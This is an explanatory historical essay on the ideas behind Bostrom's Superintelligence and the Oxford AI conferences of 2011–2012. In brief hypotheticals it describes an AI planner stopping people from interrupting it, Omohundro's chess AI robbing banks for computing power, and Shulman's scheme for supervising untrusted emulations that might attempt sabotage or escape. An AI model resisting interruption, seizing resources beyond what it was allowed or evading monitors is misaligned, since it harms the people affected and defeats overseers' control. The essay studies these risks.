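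One objection is that even a superintelligence couldn't find out what humanity would want under such strange conditions. Bostrom replies that even we can make some sensible guesses, such as that people would presumably prefer rich and happy lives to everybody sitting in a dark room in pain. A second objection is that the world's moral codes are too different to blend. But the AI doesn't have to blend them, because it is supposed to leave people alone where they still disagree. Bostrom compares this to people with different favourite dishes, who can still agree that food should not be poisonous.

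He also argues that the proposal leaves room for moral progress, prevents a small group of programmers from deciding everyone's future, and might make people less likely to fight over who builds the AI. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, since each expects that people would agree with him if they knew more.

Yudkowsky's proposal is one of several in chapter 13 that Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means specifying how an AI should work out its values instead of specifying the values. He connects Yudkowsky's idea with older philosophical theories that define "good" by the judgments of an ideal observer. In an endnote he also says the statistician I. J. Good foreshadowed some of these ideas in 1982.

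Box 11 credits Yudkowsky again, for a design in which an AI wants to be "friendly" but starts out knowing little about what that word means. The AI treats the programmers' statements about friendliness as evidence, and can correct them if it notices a typing error or a confusion. Yudkowsky described these features in 2001, ten years before Dewey's paper on value learning.

### The takeoff formula

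Chapter 4 is about how quickly an AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom calls this transition a takeoff, and it could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). He writes the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", how strongly the system resists improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI itself does all the work, so that $O$ is proportional to $I$, intelligence grows exponentially.

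Box 4 has a more dramatic example. At first, outside researchers put in a constant effort $c$ and the AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance has to fall as $1/I$, which gives $dI/dt=cI$ with $c=\ln 2/18$ per month. When the AI joins in, its own effort $I$ is added to that of the researchers:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=(c+I)\,I$$

Counting from the moment when the AI contributes as much as everyone else ($I=c$), the time it takes to reach any higher level is

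$$t=\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{2I}{I+c}$$

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. After 18 months the formula gives infinite intelligence, although Bostrom notes that physical limits would stop the growth before then.

Bostrom defines recalcitrance as whatever makes the equation true, so the equation alone doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast. That depends on how $O$ and $R$ would actually behave. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance mainly because an AI at human level could improve without better algorithms. Its owners could buy more computers, and it could read a library in weeks. He also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein only looks large to humans, so an AI might cross it in about a month.

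Yudkowsky's own treatment is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published in 2013. Its central question is how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself, or the returns on cognitive reinvestment. This is much the same problem as Bostrom's, because high returns mean that recalcitrance rises slowly or falls. Yudkowsky had also used the phrase "optimization power" in blog posts from 2008. The similarity suggests shared discussions, but the 2013 report was not necessarily Bostrom's source, since the earliest plan of the book already had a chapter on this subject.

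### Two ideas from younger critics and colleagues

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. Among other things, he asked why a very capable AI would have to be an agent with goals. He suggested it could be a tool, like map software that works out a route and shows it to the driver. Chapter 10 has a section on this suggestion, and its endnote is just "Karnofsky (2012)". Bostrom does not name him in the section or in the acknowledgments. The earliest plan, which is undated, already has "Tools" in this chapter's title, so Bostrom may have had the idea before Karnofsky's article.

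Bostrom answers that ordinary software is safe largely because it is weak. A tool that could solve any kind of problem would need to search a huge number of possible solutions, and it might find one that met the user's criterion in a disastrous way. The search might need planning too, and a good plan could begin with getting more computers and stopping people from interrupting it.

Bostrom shows how odd the results of a search can be by describing an experiment in which researchers had a program evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual capacitor. The program turned the circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. He concludes that it may be safer to build an agent on purpose, with goals that people can inspect, than to get one by accident. This is a reasonable answer to the idea of a fully general tool, but less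 so to the idea of many narrow tools. He argues mainly that narrow tools would take too long to build and could not keep up with new tasks.

Bostrom thanks Paul Christiano, a young computer scientist, for discussions, and in Box 12 of the main text he credits him with a method for defining an AI's goal without writing down human values. The AI's goal is whatever a particular person would say it should value if she were in a room with an unlimited computer and could first think for as long as necessary and run any number of copies of herself. Nobody knows how to simulate her brain, but Christiano noticed that a definition does not require a working simulation. Researchers could record a great deal of data on her responses and define her brain as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. The AI would then have to estimate what that model would output. Bostrom calls the ideas in this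 box "half-baked", but he lists Christiano's among those worth exploring.

### Whose ideas were they?

The AI developer Ben Goertzel, who had organised a conference in Oxford with Bostrom, argued in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that Yudkowsky had already put forward all the big ideas in Bostrom's book, usually in blog posts, essays and mailing lists. He thought Bostrom had given them the detail and force of good analytic philosophy, but granted that this account was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had also contributed many detailed ideas. Goertzel was also more cautious in his abstract, where he wrote that "nearly all" the core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently".

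He has some good evidence. For example, he quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined computers doing research on computers. Their speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so growth becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does in Bostrom's Box 4.

No critic seems to have argued at similar length for the opposite view, that the book was mostly Bostrom's own analysis. The publisher's description includes the words "profoundly ambitious and original", but that is advertising. Yudkowsky praised the book in *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, an online reference entry with several contributors, without saying whose ideas it contained. He called it the only introduction in book form to the basics of alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

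There are still reasons to doubt the stronger version of Goertzel's claim. Bostrom published on superintelligence in 1998, two years before the Singularity Institute existed. He and Yudkowsky belonged to the same transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s, where ideas spread quickly, and the first person to write an idea down was not always the one who thought of it. Yudkowsky wrote about "selective support" in 2001, for instance, and Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for a similar idea in 2002. Other central ideas came from neither man. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom credited Omohundro with the basic idea behind instrumental convergence.

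Goertzel is probably right that anyone who had read Yudkowsky closely would have recognised most of the book's main claims, but it is less clear that Bostrom learned them from Yudkowsky. The description of Bostrom as mainly writing up Yudkowsky's ideas is closest to the truth for coherent extrapolated volition, though even there Bostrom had to work out what the definition meant. It does not fit the work on evolution and embryos, which Bostrom did with Shulman.

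## What happened at the Oxford conferences of 2011 and 2012?

FHI handed out the early manuscript at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. Sandberg calls this the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, although AI was not its only subject. According to *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, a notice on FHI's website, the meeting ran from 14 to 17 January and brought together philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. One of its questions was "What holds together our experiences?"

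Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, lists some of the other speakers on machine intelligence. Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of machine perception and learning. Moshe Looks, from Google, suggested that enormous data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence quite unlike the traditional idea of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky talked about the foresight needed to make advanced AI safe.

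### The audience's guesses

On 16 January the organisers gave participants a short questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The organisers asked when machines would be able to substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

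The answers behind these medians varied widely. The dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people thought such machines were impossible. Many respondents gave a high probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results.

The median respondent gave IBM's computer Watson a 64.5% chance of winning its upcoming *Jeopardy!* match against the quiz show's two greatest champions. Watson won weeks later, but one correct guess is very little evidence of anyone's ability to predict events in 2050.

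Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the poll's results "with a large grain of salt". The sample was small and limited to people who had chosen to attend the conference, some of them in groups that probably shared views. Only eight respondents worked in AI or robotics. The poll is more useful as a description of the people who were offered the first draft of the book than as evidence about when AI would arrive.

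### Joining the people who wanted to build it

In December 2012 FHI hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence, at St Anne's College. The organisers described the series on PhilEvents (*5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*) as the only major one devoted wholly to creating AI with general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond". FHI also held its own conference, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December, about how such machines might affect the world.

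FHI was worried about superintelligence, but it had a good reason to host people who were trying to build it. Nearly all AI researchers were working on specialised problems, so this was one of the few places to meet people who were aiming directly at general intelligence. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for a journal issue based on AGI-Impacts, Müller (2014) wrote that the AGI community had started the connection, and thanked its members for their openness to questions of safety. In his AGI-12 keynote, "The Superintelligence Control Problem", Bostrom presented the central problem of his book to people who might one day have to solve it.

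Bostrom and Müller organised the academic side of AGI-Impacts, with help from Armstrong, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side. The Oxford Martin School's official event page, *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists Bostrom's future-technology programme as joint organiser with FHI.

Müller estimated that about 150 people attended AGI-12 and that the "vast majority" also came to AGI-Impacts. He and Bostrom elsewhere counted 111 participants across the two conferences, including seven who came only for AGI-Impacts. It is not clear why the figures differ. AGI-12 registrants got into AGI-Impacts free, and its sessions were in the afternoon, on days when AGI-12 had events in the morning. Because it was easy to attend both, the high attendance is only weak evidence that AGI researchers shared FHI's worries.

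The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. They had asked for papers on the impacts of AGI in general, but most submissions were about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue. Nine of the 13 papers and keynotes appeared in the issue.

Some of these papers disagreed with Bostrom. Kornai argued that a sufficiently rational and autonomous artificial agent would necessarily come to understand what is moral, which is close to the view Armstrong argued against in his paper on orthogonality. Other papers addressed the same problems as FHI. Potapov and Rodionov proposed that an AI could learn values from more "mature" systems instead of maximising a reward, and Yampolskiy asked how to stop an AI from satisfying its goal by some simple but useless trick.

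Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, gave one of the two keynotes. He argued that security depends on establishing and maintaining trust, and that many people and institutions, including agents of the state, undermine that trust.

The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper at either conference on how to design safe AGI. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Bill Hibbard won with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", which he presented at AGI-12. Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's Space Science and Engineering Center. He told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that he was not trying to create AI himself. He compared his work to studying climate change, which he described as another unintended consequence of things people want.

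MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) explains that a public dialogue with Muehlhauser had partly inspired Hibbard's work, and that Hibbard became a research associate at the institute during the conference. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) wrote that his prize-winning paper had been "largely forgotten", but he felt vindicated when the AI researcher Stuart Russell published a book with similar ideas.

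### Why would a chess program rob a bank?

Omohundro, whose papers on AI drives informed Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, gave the other keynote. In the published version he considers an AI whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would let it search further ahead and win more often, and money would buy more computing power. Unless its goal also gives weight to other people's property, the AI has a reason to start "breaking into computers and robbing banks". Omohundro wanted developers to use mathematical proofs of safety, and to build more powerful systems in stages with the help of systems already shown to be safe.

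The argument depends on the kind of machine one imagines. An ordinary chess program contains no information about banks. The AI in the example needs a good enough model of the world to form such a plan, the ability to carry it out, and a goal of winning so strong that nothing else stops it.

In another paper at the same conference, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this argument in detail. They separated the weak claim that an AI *could* develop such drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. They thought the weak claim was almost certainly true. Against the strong claim, they pointed out that humans are intelligent and mostly don't behave like this. Many people turn down powerful careers, and some avoid becoming more rational.

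Omohundro had argued that an AI would turn itself into an agent that consistently maximises one measure of value, because others could exploit any inconsistency in its choices. Armstrong and colleagues replied that an agent might lose only a little from being exploitable, as humans usually do, and might refuse to change because it could not be sure of keeping everything it valued. They still thought Omohundro's model was useful, just as supply and demand curves are useful even though real people don't behave exactly that way.

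Their last argument for taking the danger seriously is weaker. They noted that critics kept proposing easy solutions and that the people warning of danger found a flaw in each one. This shows that the problem is harder than it looks, but two researchers from FHI and one from the Singularity Institute judged those exchanges.

### Old predictions about AI

Armstrong and colleagues tested five famous predictions, including Omohundro's argument. They tried to judge each one by what people could have known at the time, and then by what happened.

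In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, expecting ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. They had relevant experience and a careful plan, but they were badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that progress would stall and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He was largely right, although he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. A sensible person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

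In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. The volunteers chose "true" in 27% of these and "weakly true" in 15%, which the researchers considered impressive because many of the predictions were specific. Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. The researchers concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his assessment of his own record.

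They even found predictions in John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything. Searle's doubts about the AI of his day implied, for instance, that programs based on manipulating symbols with labels like "red" and "block" would not succeed, and researchers later moved away from that approach. In his editorial, Müller summarises the five predictions as "poor, especially the optimistic ones", but the paper's verdicts are more mixed.

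The paper also repeats a result from an earlier study by Armstrong and Sotala, which used a database of AI predictions collected by the Singularity Institute. In that database, 95 predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study also reported, mistakenly, that the dates given by experts looked no different from anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so some people appeared in both groups.

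In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. Armstrong's new analysis found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of predictions by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner, which matters for any poll taken at an AGI conference.

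The study's main advice still holds despite the error. In a talk in California two months before AGI-Impacts, Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished "grind", which enough people can finish by working for long enough, from "insight". Forecasters could predict grind fairly well, but they could not predict when someone would have the insight needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem. He thought many AI forecasts treated a problem of insight as one of grind. When someone in the audience asked whether more uncertainty meant expecting AGI later, he replied that it could also come sooner, and gave an 80% chance that it would arrive in about 5 to 100 years.

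### Using brain emulations that nobody trusts

Shulman spoke on the second day about whole brain emulation. Ideally, the first widely used emulations would be copies of stable and humane people. But Shulman (2012) pointed out in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that the first useful ones might be more like brain-damaged people whom researchers had altered to work better. A company or government that waited for something more trustworthy could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't wait.

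Shulman suggested putting the unreliable emulations to work on making reliable ones, under human supervision. If hardware became a hundred times faster, a trusted team of emulations could work about a hundred times faster. An untrusted team would lose some of this speed because slower humans would have to check for sabotage and escape attempts, but he argued that the gain could still be large. The plan therefore depends on whether people can check work faster than they can do it, even when the worker may be trying to deceive them.

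*Superintelligence* cites the talk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* notes that Bostrom's bibliography lists it as a paper, although only a video and an abstract seem to be public. Some of the work behind the book reached print only through Bostrom, as with the strategy discussions between the two institutes.

### Was rigorous work possible yet?

Müller ended his editorial with doubts about the whole subject. Plans to make a superintelligence friendly or keep it confined usually assume it will be an agent with goals, "rather like us". He thought it might have no goals, perhaps because it had no desires or conscious experience. He also wondered whether anything could have goals without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If not, an AI with goals would be owed moral treatment.

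If a superintelligence need not be an agent, we can infer very little about what it would do from the word "intelligent". Researchers were studying something that did not exist, that might be far more intelligent than they were, and that would take a form they did not know. Müller worried that the results could look more like "theological speculation" than science or analytic philosophy.

Müller replied that cautious progress was better than nothing, and referred readers to Bostrom's forthcoming book for more. Earlier in the editorial he had argued that even a 3% chance of human extinction would justify the research, since nobody would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. But a passenger can avoid the crash by staying off the plane, while Müller doubted whether research could help at all. The stronger answer is probably that a paper can be useful without describing all possible superintelligences.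 Omohundro's argument, for example, applies to one kind of machine, and developers can ask whether theirs is of that kind.

Müller also noticed that none of the authors in the issue used the word "singularity" for the future of AI. He considered the word discredited among academics, and mentioned that the Singularity Institute had changed its name. But the institute itself said it had sold its annual Singularity Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion.

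### A bigger poll

The December conferences also supplied many of the respondents for the survey of AI researchers that Bostrom wanted for his book. Bostrom and Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. It asked when, if nothing seriously disrupted science, there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives the median dates, and the average probability that each group gave to an existential catastrophe.

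| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
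| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The combined median was as early as 2040 largely because 42% of the replies came from the AGI conference. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The AGI researchers were also the most worried about catastrophe, but they answered about ten days after a conference on that subject. The medians also exclude people who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for a 50% chance, but 28 gave it for a 90% chance, so 2075, the median for a 90% chance, is probably too early to represent the whole sample.

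People who considered the question silly may not have replied. Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Bostrom and Müller wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, but got only three more responses, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply disagreed with those who did.

The two polls used different standards for machine intelligence, so they don't show that experts had become more optimistic since 2011, when the median date for a 90% chance was 2150. In the 2011 poll, respondents were asked about machines that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than the later poll's standard of doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Müller blurred this distinction in his editorial when he described the later poll as being about machines that surpass humans "in nearly all respects".

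Bostrom reports the results in chapter 1 of *Superintelligence* to support his claim that human-level AI by the middle of the century was a serious possibility. But he thought the respondents gave too little probability to human-level AI arriving very late, and that superintelligence might follow it sooner than they expected. Their median probability for superintelligence following human-level AI was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. Both polls record what a few hundred people at most thought before the AI systems of the 2020s existed, so they are no guide to what experts expect today.

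In September 2013 FHI hosted another conference in Oxford, the second in Müller's series on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell gave the keynote and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. FHI was now discussing the future of AI with Russell, one of the field's best-known researchers, as well as with the small community of AGI researchers who had come to Oxford. The audience commented on the poll, and Bostrom and Müller published the full results in the conference proceedings. Sandberg gives Müller much of the credit for the success of FHI's AI conferences.
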